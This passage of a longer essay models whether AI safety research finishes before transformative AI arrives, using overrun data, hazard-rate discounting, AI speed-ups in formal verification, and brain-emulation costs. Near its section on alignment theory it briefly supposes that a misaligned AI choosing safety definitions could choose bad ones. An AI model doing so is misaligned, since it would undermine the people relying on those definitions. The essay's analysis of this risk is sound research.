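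Cotton-Barratt's simplest model spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between x, the least effort that might be enough, and y, the most that might be needed. The chance of success by the time researchers have spent an amount of effort z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. A team of 50 people would spend 1,000 researcher-years in two decades, which would give it a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. Another two decades would raise that to only 57.5 per cent, because every doubling of total effort adds 7.5 points. Reaching a 90 per cent chance would take about 800 years.

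In this model, doubling the team to 100 would have the same effect as doubling the time. This overstates the benefit of adding people, since some steps have to wait for the results of others. That waiting is one reason to start such work early.

In this model, the chance of success per year also falls as the work goes on. If the team has found nothing after 20 years, the easier possibilities have been ruled out, and its chance of success in the next 20 years is 15 per cent. With the exponential curve for conjectures, by contrast, a problem that has been open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one. Cotton-Barratt's version seems better for a programme of unknown difficulty, because a long failure is some evidence that the problem is hard. But failure can also mean that the approach was bad, as Wu points out in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. Both models assume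 that a solution exists, which Cotton-Barratt notes will be false for some problems.

### From a ten-year plan to a distribution

Suppose a team plans a ten-year research programme. It will spend three years building instruments, four collecting data, and three fitting and testing a model. These stages have to run one after another, so their durations add up to ten years. Other team members will spend six years on theory during the first two stages. The theory adds no time as long as it is ready by the end of year seven, when the team needs it to fit the model. That leaves only one year to spare, so an overrun of just over a year would delay the modelling and the end of the programme.

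The next step is to apply a distribution of overruns to the whole ten years. Most of the available data describe whole projects, so they already include delays that spread from one stage to another. Adjusting each stage separately and adding up the medians would usually give too early a date, because a few very long delays raise the total.

The rail data give a favourable case, in which people know how to do every stage. The median becomes 12 years, and a lognormal curve (which is skewed towards long delays) fitted to the rail median and 80th percentile puts the 90th percentile at about 19 years.

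The software sample shows longer overruns and is probably closer to research. The study found that a lognormal curve fitted these data too. On such a curve, if the average project takes twice as long as planned and one in a hundred takes more than eight times as long, the median project takes 1.56 times as long as planned and the 90th percentile is 3.84 times. The ten-year plan would then have a median duration of about 16 years and a 90th percentile of about 38.

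These figures cover only programmes that finish, so the evaluator also has to estimate the chance that a workable programme stops early because the money runs out, the leaders quarrel or the staff move on to something else. The risk that the approach cannot work belongs in the chance of technical success. The evidence on how often workable programmes stop early is poor. Four of the 37 theses (11 per cent) were unfinished after two semesters, and 40 per cent of the curriculum teams gave up, some of them perhaps on tasks that were never feasible. The last column of the table uses 20 per cent, which is a guess between the two.

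| Years since the start | Finished, with rail overruns | Finished, with software overruns | Finished, with software overruns and a 20% chance of never finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| 15 | 74% | 48% | 38% |
| 20 | 93% | 64% | 51% |
| 30 | over 99% | 82% | 66% |
| 40 | over 99% | 91% | 73% |

When the 20 per cent of programmes that never finish are included, the median time to completion is just under 20 years, about twice as long as originally planned. There is no longer a 90th percentile, because only 80 per cent of such programmes finish. A proposal that gives a date by which the work is 90 per cent likely to be done therefore implies that its chance of being abandoned is below 10 per cent.

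The choice of reference class has little effect on the chance of finishing within the planned ten years but a large effect on the chance of finishing within 20. If one of the stages has no known method, even the software column is too optimistic. Cotton-Barratt's model would then be the better guide to that stage, and with a range as wide as the one above, that stage would account for most of the uncertainty in the schedule.

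The estimate should also change as the programme ages. In the last column, 49 per cent of programmes have produced no result after 20 years, and about two in five of those never will. Among programmes still without a result after 30 years, nearly three in five never will produce one. A team that is ten years late and asks for five more may be right that it is close, but its funder should now consider it more likely than at the start that the team will never finish.

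## Calculating the chance of finishing in time

Ord's book is the simplest case because its schedule is a single number, five years. It keeps 80 per cent of its value because that is the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) states the principle generally. A reward with only a 60 per cent chance of still being available when it falls due is worth 60 per cent of what it would be worth now. A survival function therefore gives the discount for each date, and an evaluator who knows exactly when a project will pay off can read the project's discount from it.

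Whether the discount changes a decision depends on the alternatives. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its value to lateness, but thinks this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. To match a project that pays off immediately, a slow one has to be worth more by a factor of one divided by its chance of being on time, which is 2 at 50 per cent and 25 at 4 per cent. In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for lateness, because best options are often several times better than the runner-up.

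### Joining the two distributions

Research rarely has a fixed duration. The evaluator has to look up the survival probability for every possible finishing date and average the results, giving each date its own probability as a weight. If R is the research time, L the lead time and D the time until the deadline, the on-time probability is

P(R + L < D) = ∫ f(t) · S(t + L) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of finishing at time t (roughly, the chance of finishing in that year), and S is the deadline's survival function. The integral covers every t from zero upwards, so the chance of never finishing adds nothing to it.

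The formula assumes that R and D are independent, meaning that how long the research takes gives no information about when the deadline falls. A computer can also estimate the answer without calculus by drawing a finishing date and a deadline at random many thousands of times and counting how often the research finishes first.

The table shows an example programme with a ten-year plan, overruns like those of the software sample, and a 20 per cent chance of never finishing. It combines these assumptions with Ord's forecast of transformative AI and ignores lead time for now. The survival figures are averages over each period, interpolated from the few points that Ord published.

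| When the programme finishes | Chance of finishing then | Chance that the deadline has not arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 21% | 67% | 14% |
| After 10 to 20 years | 30% | 48% | 14% |
| After 20 to 40 years | 22% | 37% | 8% |
| After more than 40 years | 7% | 22% | 2% |
| Never | 20% | – | 0% |

The products add up to about a 38 per cent chance of finishing in time. An evaluator who believed the ten-year plan would have put the chance at 55 per cent. A three-year lead time would lower the 38 per cent to about 34 per cent. If we use Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast instead of Ord's, again with no lead time, the programme has about a 15 per cent chance, or 24 per cent if it keeps to the ten-year plan.

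Only one programme in five finishes within ten years, but these early finishes account for more than a third of the 38 per cent because the deadline is much less likely to have passed by then.

### A constant hazard rate

A simpler model makes it easier to see what drives the result. If the hazard rate h is constant and acts continuously, the chance that the deadline has not arrived by time t is exp(−ht), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The average wait for the deadline is then 1/h years. An average wait of 8 years therefore means a hazard rate of 0.125 per year, or a chance of just under 12 per cent that the deadline arrives in any one year if it has not already done so.

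Now suppose that the research also has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment, with an average wait of 20 years and so a rate of 0.05. While both are still pending, research is finishing at a rate of 0.05 and the deadline is arriving at a rate of 0.125. The chance that the research comes first is its share of the total:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.125) = 29%

If the research instead takes exactly 20 years, it finishes in time only if the deadline is more than 20 years away, which has a probability of exp(−2.5), or 8 per cent. The average duration is the same in both cases, but the uncertain programme is more than three times as likely to finish in time.

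For a given average duration, uncertainty about how long a programme will take raises its chance of finishing in time. This is because the survival curve flattens as it falls, so taking ten years less than average raises the chance by more than taking ten years longer lowers it. A programme equally likely to take 10 or 30 years has a 29 per cent chance of being on time if it takes 10 and a 2 per cent chance if it takes 30. The average is about 16 per cent, nearly double the chance for a programme certain to take 20 years.

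Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe the same effect with a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all, so the bird should discount the berries at the crows' hazard rate. But the berries may also ripen early, and this makes them worth more. If V is the value of the berries, T the date when they will most likely ripen, q the chance per unit of time that they ripen before that, and r the crows' hazard rate, the expected payoff is

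V × [ ∫ q·exp(−rt) dt + (1 − qT)·exp(−rT) ]

with the integral running from 0 to T. For a research programme, let T be 20 years, r be 0.125 and q be 0.02, which amounts to a 40 per cent chance of an early breakthrough. The on-time probability rises from 8 to about 20 per cent. A little under half of that gain comes simply from a shorter average duration, which is now 16 years, and the rest comes from the spread.

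Dasgupta and Maskin also show that a bird may sensibly start by waiting for bigger, later blackberries and then switch to the raspberries. The chance that the blackberries would ripen early made them attractive, and that chance shrinks each day they don't. Likewise, a funder who chose a long programme partly for its chance of a quick breakthrough should value it slightly less for each year that passes without one.

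The 29 per cent figure is somewhat suspect for a related reason: it depends on a programme with an expected duration of 20 years sometimes finishing in a few. In the cases where the research comes first, it takes an average of only 5.7 years. This might happen in mathematics, where one good idea can settle a problem, but it could hardly happen in a programme that has to build instruments, collect data and fit a model in that order.

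For work in stages, a better model gives each stage its own random duration. If ten stages follow one another and each takes two years on average, a stage that begins before the deadline has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80 per cent chance of finishing before it. The chance that all ten finish in time is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. That is much closer to the figure for a fixed 20 years, because long and short stages tend to cancel out.

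A wider spread of possible finish dates improves a programme's chance of finishing in time only where the deadline's probability density is falling, which on Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast means after 2028. If there were no chance of transformative AI before 2035 and a high chance soon afterwards, a programme certain to finish in 2034 would be less likely to finish in time if its finish date became less predictable.

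### An uncertain hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate of transformative AI, and using a single best guess can give a badly wrong answer for slow programmes. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.30 a year (a fast world) or 0.03 a year (a slow world). The right procedure is to calculate the probability of survival in each world and then average the two probabilities, rather than calculate survival once from the average hazard rate of 0.165.

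| Years from now | Survival, averaging the two worlds | Survival at the average hazard of 0.165 | Chance of being in the slow world if the deadline has not arrived | Hazard rate at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.165 |
| 5 | 54% | 44% | 79% | 0.086 |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 94% | 0.047 |
| 20 | 28% | 4% | over 99% | 0.031 |

The shortcut is roughly right at five years, but at twenty it understates survival by a factor of about seven. It also exaggerates the damage from delay. A programme that overruns from 10 years to 20 loses 30 per cent of its remaining value under the broad distribution and 81 per cent under the shortcut's single rate.

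After 20 years, survival is 55 per cent in the slow world and about a quarter of 1 per cent in the fast one, so the slow world accounts for over 99 per cent of overall survival. Doubling the fast world's hazard to 0.60 would lower overall survival at 20 years by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but cutting the slow world's probability from 50 to 25 per cent would halve it.

Economists ran into the same mathematics with interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value effects that lie centuries away, such as those of climate change or radioactive waste, when nobody knows what return capital will earn by then. Weitzman's answer was to average the discount factors (the present value of a future dollar in each scenario) and not the discount rates. The effective rate at time t is then a weighted average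 of the possible rates,

R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) · rⱼ

where each scenario's weight wⱼ is proportional to its initial probability times its discount factor at time t. Scenarios with high rates lose weight as their discount factors shrink. The effective rate falls continuously, at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates, and in the end approaches the lowest rate of all.

With survival probabilities in place of discount factors, the weights are the probabilities that an observer should give to each world on learning that the deadline has not arrived by time t. In the table above, the overall hazard falls from 0.165 to 0.031, even though it never falls within either world, because each year without transformative AI is evidence of living in the slow one.

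Peter Sozou published a similar result for hazard rates in 1998. In the version that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out, the hazard is constant but unknown, and the decision-maker weights each possible rate by its probability of being the true one. If those probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean k, survival to time t is

1 / (1 + kt)

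This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it falls much more slowly than an exponential in the long run. With k set to 0.165, survival is 38 per cent at 10 years and 23 per cent at 20. These figures are close to those for two equally likely worlds, so the broad result does not depend on there being exactly two. A forecast published by Open Philanthropy applied a related idea to AGI, using "beta-geometric" distributions, in which each unit of time, researchers or computing power has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The estimate of that chance was updated to reflect the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020 despite sustained effort.

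Dasgupta and Maskin point out that, in Sozou's model, a decision-maker should become more willing to wait as time passes and the reward has not disappeared, because the hazard is then probably low. This is the opposite of the inconsistency people often associate with hyperbolic discounting, such as planning to save for Christmas and then spending the money in summer. In the two-world example, a programme that needs ten years has a 40 per cent chance of being on time when it starts. If it is still unfinished after ten years, the deadline has not arrived, and the team needs another ten, its chance of being on time is 70 per cent. That improvement partly offsets the lower chance that a late team will ever finish.

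This works only if the slow world stays slow. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which measured the effect with two centuries of American interest rates, requires rates to be highly correlated over time, and the same condition applies to hazards. If the hazard were drawn afresh each year, with even odds on 0.30 and 0.03, survival would be 21 per cent after 10 years and 4 per cent after 20, and nearly all the benefit of uncertainty would be gone. So it matters why AI might be slow. A missing scientific idea could delay AI for decades, and surviving for a while would be good evidence that something is missing. A shortage of investment or a political slowdown could end within a year or two, so surviving for ten years would be weaker evidence about the next ten.

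### The value of finishing sooner

The on-time probability is the relevant figure when a funder is deciding whether a programme should exist at all. If the programme will go ahead anyway and the funder is only deciding whether to speed it up, the relevant figure is the chance that the deadline falls between the new finishing date and the old one. In every other case, the extra speed doesn't change whether the work is finished in time.

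*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) derives the general formula by averaging that chance over possible durations. It also gives a rule of thumb that starting a plan n years earlier reduces the risk by roughly f × n, where f is the yearly probability of catastrophe around the time the plan would finish. If catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of arriving in each of the next 100 years, starting five years earlier would reduce the risk by about five percentage points, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than a century.

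The essay's more realistic example is a plan to enhance human intelligence and have the enhanced people solve alignment. It assumes no chance of a solution for the first 20 years after the method exists, and then ten stages of research that take two years each on average. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, starting the plan in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the total risk by 2.3 percentage points, and starting in 10 instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8. These figures assume that catastrophe is certain unless the plan succeeds and that the enhanced people eventually find a solution, so they would be lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. On the same assumptions, a plan that starts in five years has about a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a five-year delay would reduce its value by more than a fifth.

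For a programme that takes a fixed time T, finishing a little earlier, by Δ years, gains about Δ times the deadline's probability density at the date of completion. Under a constant hazard h this is

Δ · h · exp(−hT)

The exponential is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by the time the work is nearly done, and Δ·h is the chance that it then arrives in the gap. A higher hazard lowers the first chance and raises the second. For a constant hazard, the gain is largest when h = 1/T, where the average wait for the deadline equals the research time. This maximum gain, Δ/(eT), is useful for judging how much speeding up brain emulation could achieve.

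Finishing a twenty-year programme one year earlier raises the on-time probability most when the hazard is 0.05, by about 1.8 percentage points. The gain is 1.0 point at a hazard of 0.125, less than a tenth of a point at 0.30, and about 0.8 points at 0.01. This peak also explains why the intelligence-enhancement plan gains more from an earlier start when AI develops more slowly. The plan would finish about 50 years from now, so its gain peaks at a hazard of about 0.02. Reducing the yearly chance of catastrophe from 5 to 3 per cent brings the hazard closer to that peak, and raises the value of starting in 10 years instead of 15 from 1.8 to 3.1 points.

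Broad timelines raise the value of a slow programme far more than they raise the value of speeding it up. With even odds on the fast and slow worlds, a twenty-year programme has a 28 per cent chance of finishing in time, compared with 4 per cent under the single average hazard. Finishing a year earlier adds 0.9 percentage points under the broad distribution and 0.7 under the single hazard. For a ten-year programme, finishing a year earlier adds less under the broad distribution (2.0 points) than under the single hazard (3.4 points), even though the programme is about twice as likely to finish in time under the broad distribution.

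Confusing the two values can lead to large errors in either direction. If a twenty-year programme would have gone ahead anyway and a grant only brings it forward by one year, crediting the grant with the full 28 per cent overstates its effect about thirtyfold. If nobody else would ever start the programme, judging it by the value of one year's acceleration would make a good investment look negligible.

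### Weak points of the model

The hazards of 0.30 and 0.03 are invented, but they are not outlandish, since they give survival figures between Kokotajlo's and Ord's at both 10 and 20 years. The figures depend mostly on the assumption that the fast and slow worlds are equally likely. If the slow world had a 5 per cent chance, survival at 20 years would be 3 per cent instead of 28.

Estimates of the research time are often even weaker. *Safety timelines* describes a meeting in London where fourteen people wrote down when they expected AGI and then when they expected someone to solve alignment. Very few had ever analysed the second question, and those who gave a date arrived at 2037, fifteen years after the meeting. The post optimistically treats this as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and proposes sampling from it to see how often the solution comes before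 AGI. But this curve puts almost 7 per cent of its probability on dates before the meeting. A skewed distribution that begins at zero would avoid that error, but there would still be little evidence about how hard alignment is.

Verbal answers, by contrast, are too vague. *How hard a problem is alignment* gives "Very likely not" as its answer to whether the field will be done in time on its author's timelines. That could mean a 10 per cent chance or a 2 per cent chance, and a long-shot programme might be well worth funding at 10 per cent but a waste of money at 2. A range of numbers, with the assumptions behind each end, is more useful than a single figure or a phrase.

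The model also assumes one sharp deadline, so that research loses all its value if it finishes a day late. Ord compares the approach of AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud, who notice the haze thickening but cannot say at which step they went in. In the two-world example, blurring the deadline over a couple of years hardly changes the probability of finishing in time, because the chance that the deadline falls within a year either side of a twenty-year programme's completion is under 2 per cent. It matters more that research which misses the deadline, or is only half done by then, may still be worth something.

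The assumption most likely to fail is that the time until AI arrives is independent of the time the research takes. *The benefit of intervening sooner* explicitly adopts this assumption as a simplification. But whatever makes AI arrive early, such as systems that can do much of a scientist's work, may also make the research finish early. The formula would then be too pessimistic, because it would overstate the chance that AI arrives within five years while the research takes twenty.

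## When AI progress speeds up the research as well

Capable AI speeds up the research as well as bringing the deadline closer, so an estimate that assumes research at a human pace understates the chance of finishing on time. But the link between research time and the deadline can also lower that chance. Suppose an evaluator has already allowed for help from AI, and thinks that the research will take either 5 or 20 years and that the deadline is either 4 or 15 years away, with even odds on each. The research is on time only if it takes 5 years and the deadline is 15 years away, which has a one-in-four chance if the two are independent. If the research is quick only when AI arrives early, it is always late, because 5-year research misses the 4-year deadline and 20-year research misses the 15-year one.

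### The gap and the speed-up

A small model shows how fast that is. Let W be the years of work left at a human pace, A the years until AI can usefully automate the work, G the gap between that date and the deadline, and s the speed-up during the gap. Researchers complete A years' worth of work before automation and s × G years' worth after it, so they finish in time if

s ≥ (W − A) / G

If the programme has 20 years of work left, useful automation arrives in 2 years and the gap is 1 year, the speed-up must be at least 18-fold for the programme to finish in time. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI has so far sped up progress at one leading company by a factor of 1.7. With that speed-up, the programme would need a gap of more than ten years.

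Now suppose that the research has to be followed by a physical process that takes three years however clever the researchers are, such as a long animal study. Even if AI finished all the remaining research on the day it became useful, the process would run from year 2 to year 5 and miss the year 3 deadline, so no speed-up of the research would be enough. The gap has to be long enough for both the remaining research and the process.

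| Gap between useful automation and the deadline | Speed-up needed | Speed-up needed if a 3-year process follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | impossible |
| 2 years | 9 | impossible |
| 3 years | 6 | impossible |
| 4 years | 4.5 | 18 |
| 6 years | 3 | 6 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The order of the work also matters. If the three-year process could start today, alongside the research, it would end at the deadline, and an 18-fold speed-up would again be enough.

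Nobody will know the length of the gap in advance. If it ends at a constant hazard rate and lasts one year on average, the chance of completing the remaining 18 years of work is exp(−18/s), where s is the speed-up. That is 3 per cent for a 5-fold speed-up, 37 per cent for 18-fold and 70 per cent for 50-fold. The three-year process limits the chance to 5 per cent at any speed-up, because the gap has only a 5 per cent chance of lasting at least three years.

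The gap also differs between fields. AI can already do a great deal of machine-checked mathematics, so for a programme that consists only of such work, the gap is all the time left before the deadline. A speed-up of only about 7-fold would fit twenty years of that work into three.

The same AI may also shorten the gap between useful automation and the deadline by speeding up research on AI capabilities. Suppose the gap would last five years if capabilities research continued at human pace. If AI makes both capabilities and safety research 10 times faster, the gap lasts six months, and safety researchers get five years' worth of work done in it. If AI makes both 50 times faster, the gap lasts about five weeks, and they still get five years' worth done. Completing 18 years' worth would require safety research to speed up 3.6 times as much as capabilities research.

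This makes short slowdowns more valuable than they looked for human-paced programmes. A 126-day delay hardly changes the odds that twenty years of research will finish in time. But if the delay falls within the gap and safety researchers can use the AI during it, an 18-fold speed-up lets them do about six years' worth of work.

To include all this in a simulation, the evaluator should draw the date of useful automation, the gap and the speed-up together in each run, and set the deadline at the end of the gap. Drawing the deadline separately from the time the research would take at a human pace ignores that AI progress affects both the deadline and the speed of the research.

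### Compression in software and mathematics

The best evidence for large speed-ups comes from formal verification and from formalisation, which means rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step.

For software, the usual benchmark is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its code is correct. The verification is usually said to have taken 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the whole project, including design and coding, at about 25, and estimates that doing it again would take less than 10, since much of the effort went into new research and tools. The proof took 200,000 lines to cover only 7,500 lines of code.

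In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, published proofs, written by the AI model Claude, covering 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most real projects. But the proofs establish much less than the seL4 proof does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits the programs will not crash or misuse memory, though they may still give wrong answers. Comparing the effort the two projects took would therefore not give a meaningful measure of the speed-up.

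Mathematics allows a fairer comparison, because people had already begun a task that AI later completed. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians expected to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that dozens of Claude agents had done it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If the human project would have taken five years, the agents were about 165 times faster.

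Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents running a newer model did the job again in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026). The team had a head start from a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used, and 47 smaller results from the September proof.

The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a much larger job. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff, directing dozens of agents, formalised the proof in 24 days and had to resolve 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. Nine days after that announcement, Axiom released a formal version of a 7,500-page reference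 work on algebraic geometry, which it describes in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

Much of the calendar time saved comes from many agents working at once, which requires a job that can be split up. Fermat could be split up, but Claude's early attempts at it failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating well. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones, so any agent could see what was ready to prove.

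### Known targets and automatic checkers

These formalisation projects had two advantages that most alignment research lacks. People had already proved the theorems, so the agents could follow a published route. Claude worked from a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The projects also had an automatic checker, so a failed attempt used up some computing time but didn't mislead anyone. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates nonsense while writing proofs, because the checker rejects every invalid one and the AI has to try again.

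The checker seems to be the more important of the two. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years, so it had no earlier proof to follow. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long and that nobody can yet explain why it works. Anthropic adds that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs while looking for new results, apparently to test whether it is on the right track.

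However, a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13 per cent, did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. For Fermat, a program compared Claude's statement with one already in Lean's main mathematical library. That was possible because mathematicians had long agreed on the theorem's statement.

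### How far different kinds of work compress

AI speeds up work on proofs and code the most when a program can check the results automatically. It has cut some of this work from years to days, and agents can try many approaches in parallel because it is easy to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Within a safety programme, this covers proving that a program meets its specification, looking for counterexamples to a conjecture and building most of the software that researchers use.

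Conceptual work has no such checker. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, which simplified model of the world is good enough, or what a theorem should say. AI can suggest many answers in an afternoon, but people may need months of argument to find out that an attractive one is wrong. The speed-up then depends on how fast people can judge ideas, so generating more of them may not help much.

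AI speeds up laboratory work and human development the least. It can choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel and reduce the number of rounds, which can save years. But it can't make cells divide much faster, and children born with enhanced intelligence would still have to grow up before they could do research. Some steps in brain emulation would have similar limits even after AGI.

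A programme usually mixes these kinds of work, and the part that AI speeds up least soon takes up most of the time. Suppose the 18 years of work left at the start of the gap are half proof and half conceptual, and the proofs have to wait for the concepts. If AI does the proofs 100 times faster, nine years of them take about a month. If it does the conceptual half only 3 times faster, that half takes three years, and the programme overruns a one-year gap by more than two years. To finish in time, AI would have to speed up the conceptual half about 10-fold. Speeding up the proofs 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold would save only about a month.

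### Whether alignment theory will compress

Alignment theory tries to define mathematically what makes an AI safe, which is conceptual work, and to prove that particular designs meet the definition. Optimists can argue that faster proofs also speed up the conceptual work. A researcher could propose a definition of a harmful action, have AI work out its consequences in days, and drop the definition if they are absurd. Formalisation can also expose errors that specialists have missed, as the 34 problems in the simple-groups literature show. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about software in *The proof is in the spec*, arguing that writing a formal version forces both people and AI to reason explicitly about their assumptions.

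More of the work may also become checkable. Ammann hopes to use certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A certificate might show that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep the grid stable, even where nobody could write an ordinary proof. AI would do the difficult search, and a small trusted program would check the result.

There is some evidence that AI can recognise what people meant when their formal statement is wrong. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to verify the mathematics in a technical paper. Mistakes in the definitions and statements that people had to take on trust sometimes made a theorem weaker than intended. In those cases, Claude proved the stronger version that the technical paper had claimed, although the weaker one would have been easier.

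The same experiment also supports the pessimists. It took one to two times as long as writing the paper, which is quick for formal verification but far short of the compression from years to days. The staff found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the statements.

Tolmach and Klaus conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification, modelling and the choice of abstractions. They work for a verification company, which benefits if this kind of expertise stays valuable, but Ammann, who works for a public funder, largely agrees. As proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

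This is a bigger problem for alignment than for number theory. Researchers have no agreed formal statement of "this AI will not harm anyone" to check new definitions against, and a proof based on a bad definition would pass every automatic check. They might discover the error only when a powerful system acted on it. Letting AI choose the definitions as well would save time, but a misaligned AI could choose bad ones.

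Human understanding may be another limit. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain the proof, because they already understand the hypothesis. But to decide whether a definition of safety captures what they care about, people have to understand the definition and probably many of its consequences. Even in ordinary mathematics, Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation people can follow.

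The evidence that AI can speed up proofs enormously is now strong, but the evidence on conceptual work is mostly expert opinion and one company's experiment. An evaluator should therefore estimate separate speed-ups for proof and conceptual work, with a much wider range for conceptual work. The 165-fold figure for Fermat is a reasonable guide to how fast AI might prove theorems about a definition of safety researchers have already agreed on. Applying it to the search for that definition would make almost any theoretical programme seem able to finish in time.

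## Whole-brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement

Whole-brain emulation could avoid one of the hardest parts of alignment, specifying what people value. An accurate copy of a person would have that person's values because it would work the same way as the original brain. Nobody would have to define harm mathematically or design the right reward function.

Supporters also hope to run many copies of trusted people. A careful researcher could be copied a thousand times when safety work is most urgent, and the copies might think faster than a biological brain can. They could oversee less trustworthy AI systems or make themselves more intelligent in small steps. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon presents emulation as a temporary stage that may help people build safe AI.

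Even Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research, accepts much of this. An emulated person could damage their own values while modifying their mind, or power could corrupt them, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk would probably be worth taking, given the danger from AGI. In a 2026 memo, Damon Binder, a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, is more doubtful, arguing that a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy as a copy in circumstances no human has faced. Binder adds that by the time such copies exist, developers will have put far more effort into testing and aligning AI systems, whose internal states are easier to inspect.

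### Scanning a brain and modelling its neurons

An emulation needs a scan showing how the neurons in one particular brain connect, and a model of how neurons behave. Binder compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the learned numbers that determine what the network does. The model contains the rules for how the brain uses those connections and changes them.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. A scan needs a resolution of about 15 nanometres to tell the synapses apart. Electron microscopes can achieve this, but Binder estimates that scanning a human brain with them would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, so that light microscopes can pick out the synapses and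 fluorescent antibodies can show which proteins they contain. Both methods destroy the brain, but expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Binder estimates that combining it with faster optics, which nobody has yet managed at this resolution, might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. Schons extrapolates from mice at current equipment prices and estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion, so Binder's lower figure depends heavily on better instruments.

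The model is the more uncertain part. Scientists have known for decades how neurons carry electrical signals over milliseconds. They know much less about how experience changes the brain over hours and days, as synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear. These changes depend on chemistry inside the cell that existing models mostly leave out. To work out the rules, researchers would like to examine the same synapses before and after an experience, but microscopes with enough resolution work only on dead tissue. Researchers can measure living neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

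Without these learning rules, an emulation might respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form memories or learn, so it could not do research that takes months. Slightly wrong rules might be worse, because the emulation would slowly drift away from the original person, and if it became someone else, it would lose its main safety advantage. Small chemical changes have large effects on people. Benzodiazepines impair memory, for example, and some antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Binder expects errors in the learning rules to have effects like those of long-term drug use.

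Nobody knows how much data researchers would need to learn the rules. In a typical experiment, they would grow a neuron, stimulate it, wait, and then destroy it to read its chemical state. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The number needed depends partly on how many kinds of neuron behave differently. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of David Dalrymple's fast emulation plan, mentions the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's hypothesis that the human brain has only a few hundred types of cell, each with roughly the same behaviour at every synapse. If so, researchers could study one type at a time. They would need far more data if a cell's behaviour also depends on its neighbours.

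### When emulation might arrive

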